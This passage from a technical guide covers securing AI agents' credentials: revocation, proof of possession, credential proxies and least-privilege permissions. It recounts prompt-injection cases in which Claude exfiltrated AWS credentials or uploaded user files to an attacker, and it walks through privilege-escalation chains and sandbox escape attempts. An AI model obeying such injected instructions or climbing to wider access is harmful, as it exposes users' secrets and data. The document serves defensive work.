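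*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is a NIST guideline on these problems for federal agencies and cloud providers. NIST published the first draft, IR 8587, on 22 December and took comments until 30 January. In it, NIST warns about weaknesses in how organisations protect, validate and revoke tokens, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*.

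In *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (2026), Sebastian Łaskawiec compared the draft with Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server, for the developers who maintain it. He picked out two recommendations: automatic replacement of signing keys and a way to revoke specific tokens. Automatic replacement limits how long a stolen signing key is useful, as expiry does for a stolen token, as long as services stop accepting the old key.

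The draft wasn't specifically about agents. KPMG, the consultancy, noted at the time that guidance tailored to them was still to come.

### Passing the news to other services

If the reporting agent also used an outside company's database, disabling its account in the cluster wouldn't end a session it had already opened with that database. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework (SSF) provides a standard way for one service to subscribe to another's security events and receive a signed message when one occurs.

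Two companion standards define the events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions and credentials, such as a session being revoked. Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers changes to accounts, such as an account being compromised or disabled.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues would let any party subscribe to warnings, including the agent, its tools and the model provider. A service that receives a warning should reduce the agent's access, for instance by ending its session, discarding a stored token or checking its permissions again. It must do so "without undue delay" and must not keep relying on an earlier decision that the warning has made invalid.

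This could shorten revocation from an hour to seconds, but subscribing is optional, so the team has to ask each provider whether it subscribes. The draft also sets no time limit for "undue delay". Finally, the receiver has to recognise the identity named in the message. A storage service that identifies the agent only by its cloud role can't use a warning about `system:serviceaccount:reports:reporting-agent` unless the cloud keeps a record that connects the two.

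Token revocation is better supported for human users than for software. For example, Microsoft Entra's continuous access evaluation lets participating services refuse a token soon after an administrator disables the account behind it, but fewer services offer this for applications than for human users. In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposes a single request that would revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. This suits human users, but a workload signs in again automatically, so the request would achieve little unless someone had disabled the workload's identity first.

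### Proof of possession

All these measures leave some time during which a copied bearer token works. Proof of possession can remove that time altogether for a thief who has the token but not the private key that goes with it. NIST recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth standard, as a remedy for many kinds of token theft. It works as follows:

1. The agent's code creates a pair of keys and uses the private key to sign its request for an access token.
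2. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. For every call, the agent's code signs a small proof that contains the HTTP method, the address, the current time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks the proof's signature, confirms that the public key matches the one in the token, and compares the other details with the request it received.

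A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce the proof. If the thief copies both the token and its proof, they can only repeat that call to the same address for a short time, and a service that records the unique numbers can reject the repeated call.

With mutual TLS, the check happens when two programs open an encrypted connection. Each presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. An access token can carry a fingerprint of the agent's certificate. This suits services that connect directly, but many companies put a proxy or load balancer in between. The proxy ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens another, so the service receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's.

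WIMSE, the IETF group on workload identity, is developing proof tokens that remain valid when a proxy forwards them. The agent holds an identity token that contains its public key. For each message, its code uses the matching private key to sign a second, very short-lived token with an audience, an expiry time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the identity token. The proxy forwards both tokens. WIMSE also has a method that signs parts of the HTTP request itself, including a digest of its contents, so the service can detect if anyone changes the figures in a report along the way.

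Proofs of possession that travel with the message aren't tied to the connection, so somebody could relay or replay one if a service accepts it outside its intended context. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes, restricted audiences and checks for reused numbers, so expiry is still necessary with proof of possession.

Its benefit also depends on where the private key is stored. If the agent's code saves the key in a file beside the token, a thief can copy both, and the chance that the stolen pair still works after t minutes goes back to 1 − t/L. ("Keeping credentials away from the model and its sandbox" covers safer places for both.) Security hardware can hold a key that no program can copy. An attacker on the machine could still use that key, but only until they were removed, whereas a copied bearer token would work until it expired.

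AWS's temporary credentials partly protect against theft, because the agent's code signs each request with a secret key that it never sends. A thief who reads the storage service's logs therefore can't sign new requests, but one who copies the whole credential from the agent's memory can.

Most of the reporting agent's other credentials don't support proof of possession. Its Kubernetes token, SPIFFE identities in JWT form and the token returned by Anthropic's token exchange are all bearer tokens. Adding DPoP between the agent and one database would protect that database's tokens, but a thief could still copy the Kubernetes token and exchange it for cloud credentials. The specification for WIMSE proof tokens is still a draft.

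A service that receives bearer tokens can't always detect a stolen one by checking for reuse. Claude Tag sends the same identity token to a customer's gateway for about five minutes, with the same unique identifier on every request. A gateway that rejected repeated identifiers would block Claude after its first call, so it has to accept them, even from a thief who has copied the token.

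## Keeping credentials away from the model and its sandbox

The reporting agent's code needs a credential to fetch `week-02.csv`, but the model only needs the file's contents. If the credential never reaches the model, a hostile instruction in a sales file can't make the model reveal it. The instruction can still make the agent use the credential to fetch other files, so a team has to consider both who holds a credential and who can get it used.

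A program holds a credential if it can copy the credential's value. It can cause the credential's use if it can get another program to send a request with that credential attached. Let P be the set of requests that a bearer credential permits, and Q the set that the other program will send. A hijacked agent, meaning one that follows an attacker's instructions, then gives the attacker the following:

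| The hijacked agent can | Requests available to the attacker | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the credential | All of P, from any machine | Until the credential expires or someone revokes it |
| Only cause its use | P ∩ Q (requests in both sets), through the agent | Until the team stops the agent or cuts it off |

Suppose the role can read every file in `sales-exports`, but the program that holds its credential fetches only the current week's files. An attacker who controlled only the agent could read one week of sales data, but an attacker with a copy of the credential could read years of it.

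### What happens to a secret in the context

The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues says the language model "MUST NOT" have access to the agent's credentials or any others that its tools and services need. Otherwise the model could use them or disclose them after a prompt injection.

If the operator puts a token in the opening instructions, a run of 20 turns typically sends it to the model provider 20 times. The token may also end up in a saved transcript or in notes the agent keeps for later runs. Instructions in a hostile file could lead the model to open a web address containing the token, which would send the token to whoever runs that site. The draft recommends that services receiving tokens log only an identifier or a hash, because full tokens in logs are easy to steal.

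The rule mentions only the model, but a model that can run shell commands can print any file the shell can open, and the output enters its context. For such an agent, the credential must also stay out of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent runs code the model writes.

In a February 2026 security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the AWS credentials file in the colleague's home folder, encode it and send it to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs.

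All 25 runs used the same prompt, so 96% isn't a general success rate for attacks. On a benchmark of prompt injections, the same post reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The attack in the exercise was harder to defend against because the instruction came from the user, so a filter had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the files Claude could read and the addresses it could reach would have stopped the attack.

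### Six places to keep a token

From weakest to strongest, the usual places are:

| Where the token is | What a hijacked agent could copy |
|---|---|
| The prompt | The token, without using any tool to find it |
| An environment variable | The token and every other secret in the same environment, with one command |
| A file the agent's shell can read | The token, and each new one that replaces it |
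| A cloud metadata endpoint | A fresh token for the machine's account, whenever it asks |
| A separate tool server | Only what the tools return |
| A proxy outside the sandbox | Only what the permitted services return |

The largest difference is between the fourth row and the fifth. A hijacked agent with a shell can copy the token from any of the first four places, which are ordered mostly by how easily the token leaks by accident.

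Environment variables are named settings that a program passes to every program it starts. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes how keys in a developer's shell configuration pass into the agent's session and then to the commands it runs. A test script that prints its environment when it crashes could therefore put the keys into the model's context even without an attack.

Anthropic originally had a similar weakness in Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents. Code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its environment. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an attacker with those credentials could have started new, unrestricted sessions. The post argues against relying on narrower tokens alone, because that assumes Claude can't find a harmful use for a limited token. Anthropic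 instead moved OAuth tokens to a vault outside the sandbox. This makes the tokens harder to steal, but narrow permissions are still needed because a hijacked agent can still cause the tokens to be used.

A file is slightly safer than an environment variable because a program has to open it, and the operator can leave it out of the sandbox. But operators share files without checking them for secrets. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials, and suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs.

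With a metadata endpoint, there may be no token stored on the disk or in its backups. A firewall rule can block the sandbox from reaching the endpoint. If the operator forgets that rule, the endpoint can be worse than a token file, because the machine's account may have more permissions than the agent's own.

A tool server holds the credential and offers the agent specific operations. The agent must have no other way to use that credential. AWS points out that an MCP server running on a developer's laptop uses credentials from the developer's environment, which a coding agent's shell can often use too. The agent can then reach the same data without going through the server. AWS marks requests that pass through its managed MCP servers, so an administrator can forbid deletions made that way, but the rule doesn't apply when the agent runs `aws s3 rm` in its shell.

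A tool server and a proxy protect equally well against the copying of credentials. The proxy also covers requests from code the agent writes, which nobody could have turned into a tool beforehand. A tool server can limit requests more tightly, for example to "read this week's file", whereas a proxy often permits any request to a given host. The tool server may therefore be the better choice for an agent with a fixed task.

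The reporting agent has only two tools, one for reading the bucket and one for adding rows, so the model can't open the token file in the agent's pod. If the team later lets the model run Python on the sales files, that code could read the token, so the team would have to run it in a sandbox that has no token.

### One request through Agent Proxy

Claude Tag uses the last of the six arrangements. Anthropic calls the component Agent Proxy, and all network requests from the sandbox have to pass through it. Suppose the sales team connects a channel to an AWS role and asks Claude how many files are in `sales-exports`:

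1. Anthropic starts a sandbox for the Slack thread, without the team's credentials in it.
2. Claude runs an AWS command in the sandbox, and the AWS software prepares a request to the storage service.
3. Agent Proxy compares the request's destination with the connections that an administrator has attached to the channel, and finds the AWS role.
4. Anthropic issues an identity token for the channel's agent, and AWS exchanges it for temporary credentials. If the proxy still has valid credentials from an earlier sign-in, it can skip this step.
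5. Agent Proxy signs the request with those credentials and forwards it to AWS.
6. AWS checks the role's permissions and returns the list of files. Claude counts them and replies in the thread.

A hijacked agent could copy the list of files, but the only AWS credential in the sandbox would be a dummy. The blogger derivai inspected a Claude Tag session and reported in *Inside Claude Tag for Slack* that the AWS key variable contained the text `proxy-injected`. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes a similar proxy, which removes the signature made with the dummy key and signs the request again with the real one.

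If no connection matches at step 3, Agent Proxy forwards the request without a credential if an administrator has listed the host or the sandbox's general network setting allows it. By default, that setting allows a documented set of package libraries and developer sites. Agent Proxy blocks all other unmatched requests.

The host list for a new AWS connection starts with `*.amazonaws.com`, so Agent Proxy will sign requests to any AWS service. Anthropic advises administrators to keep this entry for the first test and then narrow it to the hosts Claude needs. Until they narrow it, Q includes almost everything the role permits.

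Claude may also reuse one sign-in for most of an hour across several threads in the same channel, so an investigator can't expect a separate sign-in record for each request.

Web requests are normally encrypted, so to add a credential, a proxy has to decrypt the request, insert the credential and encrypt the request again. The operator has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real site.

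### Separate accounts in Kubernetes

A company that runs its own cluster can build much of this from standard parts. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) proposes a reference architecture for agents on Kubernetes. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, so every safeguard has to work whatever the model does.

Each agent and each class of tool server gets its own service account. The tool servers hold the credentials for changing anything, and agents reach these servers through a gateway that checks each call. Agent pods can't contact the Kubernetes API server directly. They keep one cloud role, which only allows them to call the model, so a hijacked agent might still steal model access.

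Code written by the model runs in a third kind of pod, which has no account permissions and no outside network access. Kubernetes normally adds a service-account token to every pod, and the architecture turns this off for code sandboxes:

```yaml
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
```

This setting removes only the token that Kubernetes adds by default. The reporting agent's pod definition requests its cloud token explicitly, so a team that copied the definition for a sandbox and added this setting would still mount the cloud token unless it also deleted that token's volume.

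As a second safeguard, a monitoring tool called Tetragon kills any sandbox process that tries to open a token file. The published rule covers two folders, the standard Kubernetes one and the one for Amazon's EKS. It doesn't cover `/var/run/secrets/cloud`, where the reporting agent's token is, so the team would need to add that path.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attack success or slowdown. The evaluation consists of four attacks worked through on paper and a table matching ten threats to the safeguards. In one of the attacks, an injection makes the agent write a script that looks for a token and then tries to break out of the sandbox. The script finds no token, Tetragon stops it when it looks in the usual folder, and it has no network route for sending anything out.

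The reasoning is plausible, but the paper's only author also judged which threats each safeguard covers, and the paper describes no tests by attackers. It proposes experiments such as switching off the upper layers one at a time to see whether the next layer stops the attack on its own. Until somebody runs these experiments, the architecture is better used as a checklist than as evidence that the safeguards work together.

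### What a proxy costs

A proxy that serves fifty agents can use the credentials of all fifty, so taking over the proxy gives an attacker far more access than hijacking a single agent. With federation, the proxy doesn't need to store permanent cloud keys, but the attacker could still obtain temporary credentials. Docker describes another way to reduce what the proxy stores, which is to have it fetch a secret from a tool on the host machine when it needs one.

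Proxies are also often newer and less tested than the software around them. Anthropic found that the standard isolation tools across its products held up, but the proxy it had built to allow only approved addresses failed. A team that builds its own proxy should expect to spend much of its review time there.

Agent Proxy carries only HTTP and HTTPS, so Claude can't use it for SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to remote machines, or for a database's native protocol. If `weekly_summary` were in a database without a web interface, the team would need a tool server for it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the default settings for Google Cloud connections also block gRPC, a common format for calls between services.

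These gaps vary by product. According to its *Security Model*, the Claw Patrol proxy completes SSH and Postgres logins with the real credential, then passes the open session to the agent.

Some programs inside the sandbox ignore proxy settings. The standard `fetch()` function in Node.js, for example, connects directly by default. If the operator has blocked direct connections, the program fails. If not, its request goes out without a credential, so the service should refuse it, but the request still bypasses the proxy's log and its restrictions on destinations.

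When the proxy stops, every agent behind it loses access to its services. A second copy of the proxy reduces this risk but adds another machine that can use all the credentials.

These drawbacks seem worth accepting for an agent that runs its own code and reads text from outsiders, because otherwise a single injected command could copy a usable credential. They are harder to justify for the reporting agent while it has only two fixed tools.

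### What a hijacked agent can still request

A proxy can work as designed and still let data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was an approved address.

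The attacker had supplied their own credential, so they didn't need to steal one. Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there. It fixed this case with a second proxy, which passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token. A proxy that attaches credentials should likewise reject or replace any that arrive from the sandbox.

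A proxy that checks only the credential would still forward a harmful request, such as one caused by an injected instruction to double the northern region's sales figures. A stricter proxy could reject figures above some limit, but it would still accept a plausible false number.

Responses can also expose credentials to the agent. If a permitted service has a test page that displays the headers it received, the agent could request that page and read the bearer token that the proxy attached. A signed AWS request wouldn't reveal its secret key this way. Some permitted requests create a new credential and return it in the response, where the agent can copy it ("Choosing the permissions of an agent's role" explains how to block such requests).

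## Choosing the permissions of an agent's role

The role's permission policy determines which buckets the reporting agent can open. If the policy allows access to every bucket, as the old shared key did, the agent can read the payroll files even with an exact trust policy and short-lived credentials.

If `weekly_summary` is a table in AWS's DynamoDB database service, the policy needs two statements:

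```json
[
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::sales-exports/*"
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "dynamodb:PutItem",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:123456789012:table/weekly_summary"
  }
]
```

The agent may read any file in the `sales-exports` bucket and write rows to `weekly_summary`. AWS refuses any request that a policy statement doesn't explicitly allow. The agent can't list the bucket's files, because that takes a separate permission, so its code has to work out the file name from the date.

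Even this policy lets the agent overwrite last week's figures, though not delete them. `PutItem` adds a row, but if the table already has a row with the same key, it replaces that row. To prevent this, the team could move the writing to a tool server that rejects writes to existing keys.

A developer in a hurry might skip all this and attach AWS's ready-made full-access policies for the two services, which allow every storage and database action on every resource in the account:

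| | The agent's own policy | What full access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Files in `sales-exports` | Every other bucket, including payroll, and every table |
| Write | Rows in `weekly_summary` | Any file and any row |
| Delete | Nothing | Files, buckets and whole tables |
| Share | Nothing | Opening a bucket to outsiders by changing its access rules |

The agent would work equally well with either policy, so its normal operation wouldn't reveal the excess permissions. The last row is the easiest to miss, because "full access to storage" doesn't sound like it includes control over who else has access.

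AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, and to choose permissions by how much damage they would accept if it did. With the two-statement policy, the worst case is that somebody learns the contents of `sales-exports` and the summary table fills with false figures. This is true only if the agent can't use its permissions to gain other permissions.

### Following permissions to other identities

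Some permissions let an agent act as another identity. An agent with such a permission can use that identity's permissions, as well as those of any other identities it can then act as.

Let P(x) be the permissions of identity x, and let N(S) be the set of identities that a program with the permissions S can act as. An identity belongs to N(S) if S allows the program to assume it, to create a key or token for it, or to run code on something that already operates under it. The calculation starts with the role's own permissions and repeats one step:

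R₀ = P(role)

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ P(x) for every x in N(Rₖ)

The process stops when a round adds no new identities, which must happen because an account has a finite number of them. Mathematicians call the result a closure.

Suppose the sales files arrive with inconsistent dates, and a small cloud function called `format-dates` cleans them up. The function breaks every few weeks, so a developer lets the agent update its code. The function only rewrites dates, but it runs under a role called `batch-tools`, which it shares with several other jobs, so any code the agent adds can use all of that role's permissions.

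| Round | Whom the agent can now act as | How | What this adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its own role | By signing in as usual | Read `sales-exports`, write to `weekly_summary`, update `format-dates` |
| 1 | `batch-tools` | By putting its own code into `format-dates` | Start machines and give them the `deployer` role |
| 2 | `deployer` | By starting such a machine and running code on it | Everything in the account, because `deployer` is an administrator |
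| 3 | Everyone else | By creating keys for them | Nothing new, so the calculation stops |

Cloud providers check some of these steps. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that AWS restricts which role a caller may pass to a new machine, and that Google Cloud requires permission to act as the service account involved. In the example, AWS makes this check in round 2, but `batch-tools` passes it. The check doesn't apply in round 1 because the function had its role before the agent changed the code. If the developer withdraws the permission to update `format-dates`, the calculation stops at round 0.

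The closure covers only routes that appear in policies, so it would miss a database password that somebody saved in a spreadsheet in `sales-exports`. It also misses the influence one agent can have on another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by several agents in one company may combine. If a second agent reads `weekly_summary` and emails its contents to customers, an instruction that the reporting agent writes into the table might change what the second agent does. A cautious team could add the second agent's permissions to the reporting agent's reach, although this overstates the danger if the second agent usually ignores such instructions.

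Few companies could do this by hand for hundreds of roles. "Testing that the controls hold" covers the tools for it.

### Blocking the routes to more access

The simplest way to keep an agent from taking on other identities is to leave out the permissions that allow it. For Google Cloud, Anthropic warns administrators not to give Claude `iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken`, `iam.serviceAccounts.signJwt` or the right to create service account keys, because Claude could then obtain a Google credential that works outside Claude. The exception is when an administrator wants Claude to act as a service account. The grant then belongs on that account's own policy, because a grant on the whole project would cover every service account in it.

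In AWS, the permissions to watch include those for assuming roles, passing roles to machines, creating access keys and editing policies. An agent that can edit its own role's policy effectively has every permission.

People add permissions by mistake, so AWS also offers three kinds of upper limit. Leaving aside grants that an administrator attaches directly to a resource, which can follow different rules, a session gets only what all four policies allow:

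effective permissions = role's policy ∩ permission boundary ∩ organization's limit ∩ session policy

A permission boundary is a policy that a security team attaches to a role to cap what the role can do. If the boundary covers only `sales-exports` and `weekly_summary`, the agent can't open the payroll files even after a developer attaches the full-access policies. The chain through `format-dates` also fails at round 1, because the boundary doesn't allow updating functions. But a boundary limits only its own role, so if it allows the agent to assume another role, the agent gets all of that role's permissions.

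In AWS, a service control policy is an organization-wide limit that applies to every principal in an account or group of accounts. A central team could use one to stop all agent roles from creating access keys. AWS suggests tagging these roles with `Usage` set to `Agent`, which also makes it easy to list the ones that have no boundary. Resource control policies set a similar limit on the resource, whoever is calling.

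A session policy narrows the permissions of one session. The reporting agent's code could include one in its request to the token service, so that this Friday's session can read `week-02.csv` and no other file. AWS's example instead attaches a ready-made read-only policy. That policy would prevent writing, but the session could still read every bucket the role can read.

Whoever requests a session also chooses its session policy. An attacker who copies the agent's Kubernetes token can request a session without a session policy and get everything the role allows. Session policies help when trusted code requests the credentials and passes them to a tool, but they add very little protection if the attacker can make the request. Permissions boundaries and organization-wide limits apply no matter who requests the session.

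A team that uses a ready-made coding assistant usually can't add session policies to the assistant's calls. The team can instead create a separate role for the assistant and put a boundary on that role, because a boundary on the developer's own role would also restrict the developer.

Claude Tag's filter for Google Cloud, which by default blocks requests that create credentials, shows how many indirect ways an agent could gain more access. According to Anthropic, Agent Proxy refuses every request to more than 35 services. Some, such as Secret Manager, handle credentials directly. Others, such as Cloud Build and Cloud Scheduler, are presumably included because they can run work under another service account. For the remaining services, Agent Proxy mostly filters by method name. For instance, it refuses methods whose names begin with `generate` and end in `Token`, except for a Bigtable method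 that returns no credential. It also refuses any change to a resource's access policy.

A filter based on names can miss a method with an unexpected name. It can also only be turned on or off for a whole connection, so if Claude needs Cloud Build, the administrator has to turn the filter off for that connection and rely on the role's permissions.

### When nobody knows the task in advance

The reporting agent does the same job every Friday, so its policy can stay the same. The agent that investigates why sales fell in the north needs different permissions from one run to the next. AWS points out that an agent's code shows which tools are available, but not which ones the agent will use or how.

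One approach is to run the agent with broad access in a test environment, record its calls, and grant only the permissions it used. This works for repetitive jobs but misses rare needs. If the agent needs the returns database in one run out of twenty, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten recorded runs won't include it. The agent then fails when it needs the data, and somebody may respond by granting too much access. The logs can also include access the agent used but didn't need, and a policy based on them would make that access permanent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

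Another approach is to give each tool its own role or session policy, so the tool that reads the bucket can't write to the table. This limits the damage from a faulty or malicious tool. It protects much less against a hijacked agent, which can call all its tools and so has their combined permissions.

The third approach is to grant permissions for each task and withdraw them afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity. Granting permissions this way used to be impractical for human staff, because nobody could change an employee's access for every job. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents are different because their tasks arrive as text, from which a program can work out the permissions.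 In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes doing this with an upper limit for the agent's role, a classifier that reads the task, and a list of forbidden combinations.

Both works argue that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however clever it is. This seems right as long as the agent can't find or create another. The argument also depends on somebody interpreting the task correctly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that tasks can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests that go beyond what the user intended.

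Permissions that last for a whole task can also last too long. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that must copy a timeout setting from one file to another. The agent needs the second file for only part of the job, but an ordinary allowlist keeps that file accessible for the whole run. The paper's proposed system, PORTICO, grants access to the file for that step and then revokes it. The agent can only request access that the task's rules already list, so a hostile note can't add a new file to the list.

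### Experiments on task-scoped permissions

Without such limits, a system relies on the model to refuse hostile instructions. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 500 carefully crafted attacks per model in each of two agent designs. On average, 90.55% of the attacks succeeded when the agent decided step by step, and 79.05% succeeded when it planned first. Anthropic reported a far lower rate for Claude Opus 4.7 on a different benchmark. These rates depend heavily on the model and the attacks, so they are useful only for comparisons within one experiment.

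Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a language model write the permissions. It reads the user's task and produces rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules. In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. The rules at first allow only a search for Alice's email.
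2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack.
3. A solver, a program that compares the two sets of rules mathematically, finds that the new set allows more. The change needs approval.
4. The agent learns the right Slack name, and the model proposes restricting posts to that name. The solver finds that this only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
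5. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model falls for this and proposes adding the tool for sending email, the change needs approval.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, leave the choice to mathematics. Services such as Gmail offer OAuth scopes, each of which allows a set of operations. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers it:

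minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that at least one chosen scope allows each planned call

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, and the weight of a scope is the number of operations it allows. Suppose a plan needs two calls. One scope allows 12 operations, including both calls. Two narrower scopes allow 5 and 2 operations, each covering one of the calls. MiniScope chooses the narrower pair, which has a total weight of 7, and prompts the user to approve it.

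In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) set out to separate a model's decision from its result. He recorded the next request a model made after reading a hostile instruction, then sent the same request to a service under a broad token and under tokens limited to the task. He wrote the limits by hand for 128 scenarios and used five small models that run on a local machine.

| | Attack success, before and after | Task completion | Overhead |
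|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark, 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB | Maintained on both | 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo need approval |
| MiniScope | Not measured | Not measured | 1–6% more time, and approval for 18–60% of simulated requests |
| Task-limited tokens (Hagverdiyev) | 8.9–37.8% to 0%, depending on the model | Not measured in the main test | About 2 ms per request in total, as with a broad token, or 14–24 ms with a separate policy server |

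The columns are hard to compare, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that the field has no agreed criteria. It recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, the burden on users and delay, as well as attacks.

Progent's headline figures come from tests in which the system automatically approved every proposed rule change. The solver therefore blocked no changes, and the improvement came from the language model writing sensible rules. With the initial rules fixed for the whole task, attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5%. It fell to 0% when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion of them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could make Progent loosen its own rules. The solver detects such a change, but somebody still has to refuse it. Progent's AgentDojo tests also let agents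 use non-sensitive read-only tools freely, so they provide little evidence about restricting what an agent reads.

Hagverdiyev's count of zero harmful executions under the limited tokens was almost certain in advance, because he counted an execution as harmful if the request was outside the task's permissions, and the limited tokens block exactly those requests. The zero shows that the checking code worked. The results under the broad token are more informative. The models chose 2,054 forbidden actions in 6,374 valid decisions, and the service carried out 1,649 of them. The other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to the defence, but an ordinary before-and-after test might have credited those failures to it.

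In a smaller test on AgentDojo, Hagverdiyev recorded 11 successful attacks in 24 runs with broad permissions and none in 24 with limited ones. The agents completed 5 of the users' tasks with broad permissions and 6 with limited ones, so the limits didn't appear to hinder them, but they completed few tasks in either case.

In the MiniScope paper, Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose permission scopes. The best commercial models found the smallest sufficient set in 70–83% of cases, and open models did so in 20–34%. The researchers also checked the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered at the time and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only features, but its scopes allowed 50 operations, including deletion, although 32 would have been enough.

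There may also be no single smallest set of sufficient permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's analysis doesn't discuss this. If one sufficient set exposes the user's files and another exposes the calendar, neither contains the other, and counting operations doesn't show which the user would rather expose. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route.

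These controls stop attacks that misuse a permitted tool only if the rules also restrict the tool's arguments. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes furthest in restricting them, with a system that issues a signed token for each approved action. In its banking example, the permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The system refuses the payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, such as a retrieved document. The paper reports that no attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4 in tests using 949 from the AgentDojo benchmark and 1,054 from InjecAgent. Each result comes from a single run, and the guarantee depends on somebody labelling the trusted sources correctly.

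This check wouldn't protect the reporting agent from a doubled sales figure. The agent turns the contents of sales files into rows of a table, so every legitimate figure also comes from text that an attacker may have written. If the team marked the files as untrusted, the agent couldn't do its job, and if the team marked them as trusted, the false figure would pass the check.

### Permanent access or access for each task

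Standing privilege is permission that remains available between tasks. Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much of it an agent should have.

Anthropic argues for generous access based on its experience running Claude Tag internally. Each connected system makes the others more useful, because Claude can combine a Slack thread, a document, a support ticket and a database query in one answer. An agent that has to ask for access to each of these may never find the connection between them. Anthropic relies on boundaries between channels to keep the access from spreading, and on administrators to reduce it.

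The same combinations also help an attacker who wants to read something valuable in one system and publish it through another. Somebody also has to cut access back, and AWS warns that developers tend to add permissions as an agent gains new tools without removing the unused ones. Unused permissions are easy to leave in place because nobody complains about them.

Advocates of zero standing privilege want a system to grant access for each task and revoke it when the task ends. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* makes this case against Claude Tag. It agrees that an agent should have its own identity, but objects that an administrator's settings stay in force until someone changes them, without a fresh check that each action is acceptable for that user at that moment. Curity sells a product that makes such checks, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the objection fairly describes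 how a fixed role works.

Curity defines zero standing privilege as having no valid credentials between tasks. The reporting agent nearly meets that definition already, because its cloud session expires soon after the agent finishes on Friday. But its permission to obtain a new session lasts all week, so anyone who can start a pod under its account can get a session on any day. If the agent runs for ten minutes a week, allowing access to the role only during those ten minutes would make it unavailable 99.9% of the time.

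That would help against somebody who takes over the account between runs, but not against a hostile sales file, because the agent reads the file during the ten minutes when its access is open. Shortening access helps against injection only if the task's permissions are also narrower than the permanent role's would have been.

Granting access separately for each task also has drawbacks. The agent can't start if the system that grants access is down. If a person has to approve each grant, they may stop reading the requests. In MiniScope's simulation, a user who always chose "Always allow" soon received no more requests, and had in effect recreated permanent access. Anthropic plans to let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access. This compromise seems sensible for an agent with unpredictable work, provided that its permanent permissions are mostly harmless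 and the approvals are rare enough for people to read.

For the reporting agent, per-task access would probably make things worse. It needs the same two permissions every week, so a grant for each task would be no narrower than its current role. Some program would have to enable the role on Fridays and disable it afterwards, and that program would need permission to edit the role's policies. Anyone who took over that program could give the role any permission, unless a boundary prevented it.

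## Agents that act for a user or for another agent

When the reporting agent runs on Friday, no user is waiting for an answer, and its own two permissions determine what it can do. Many other agents answer questions from staff. Suppose a company runs `hr-agent`, whose service account can read the payroll table. Tom, the payroll manager, may also read that table, but Priya in marketing may not. If either asks the agent about salaries, the outcome depends on whose identity the agent's request carries to the database.

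### Impersonation, own identity and delegation

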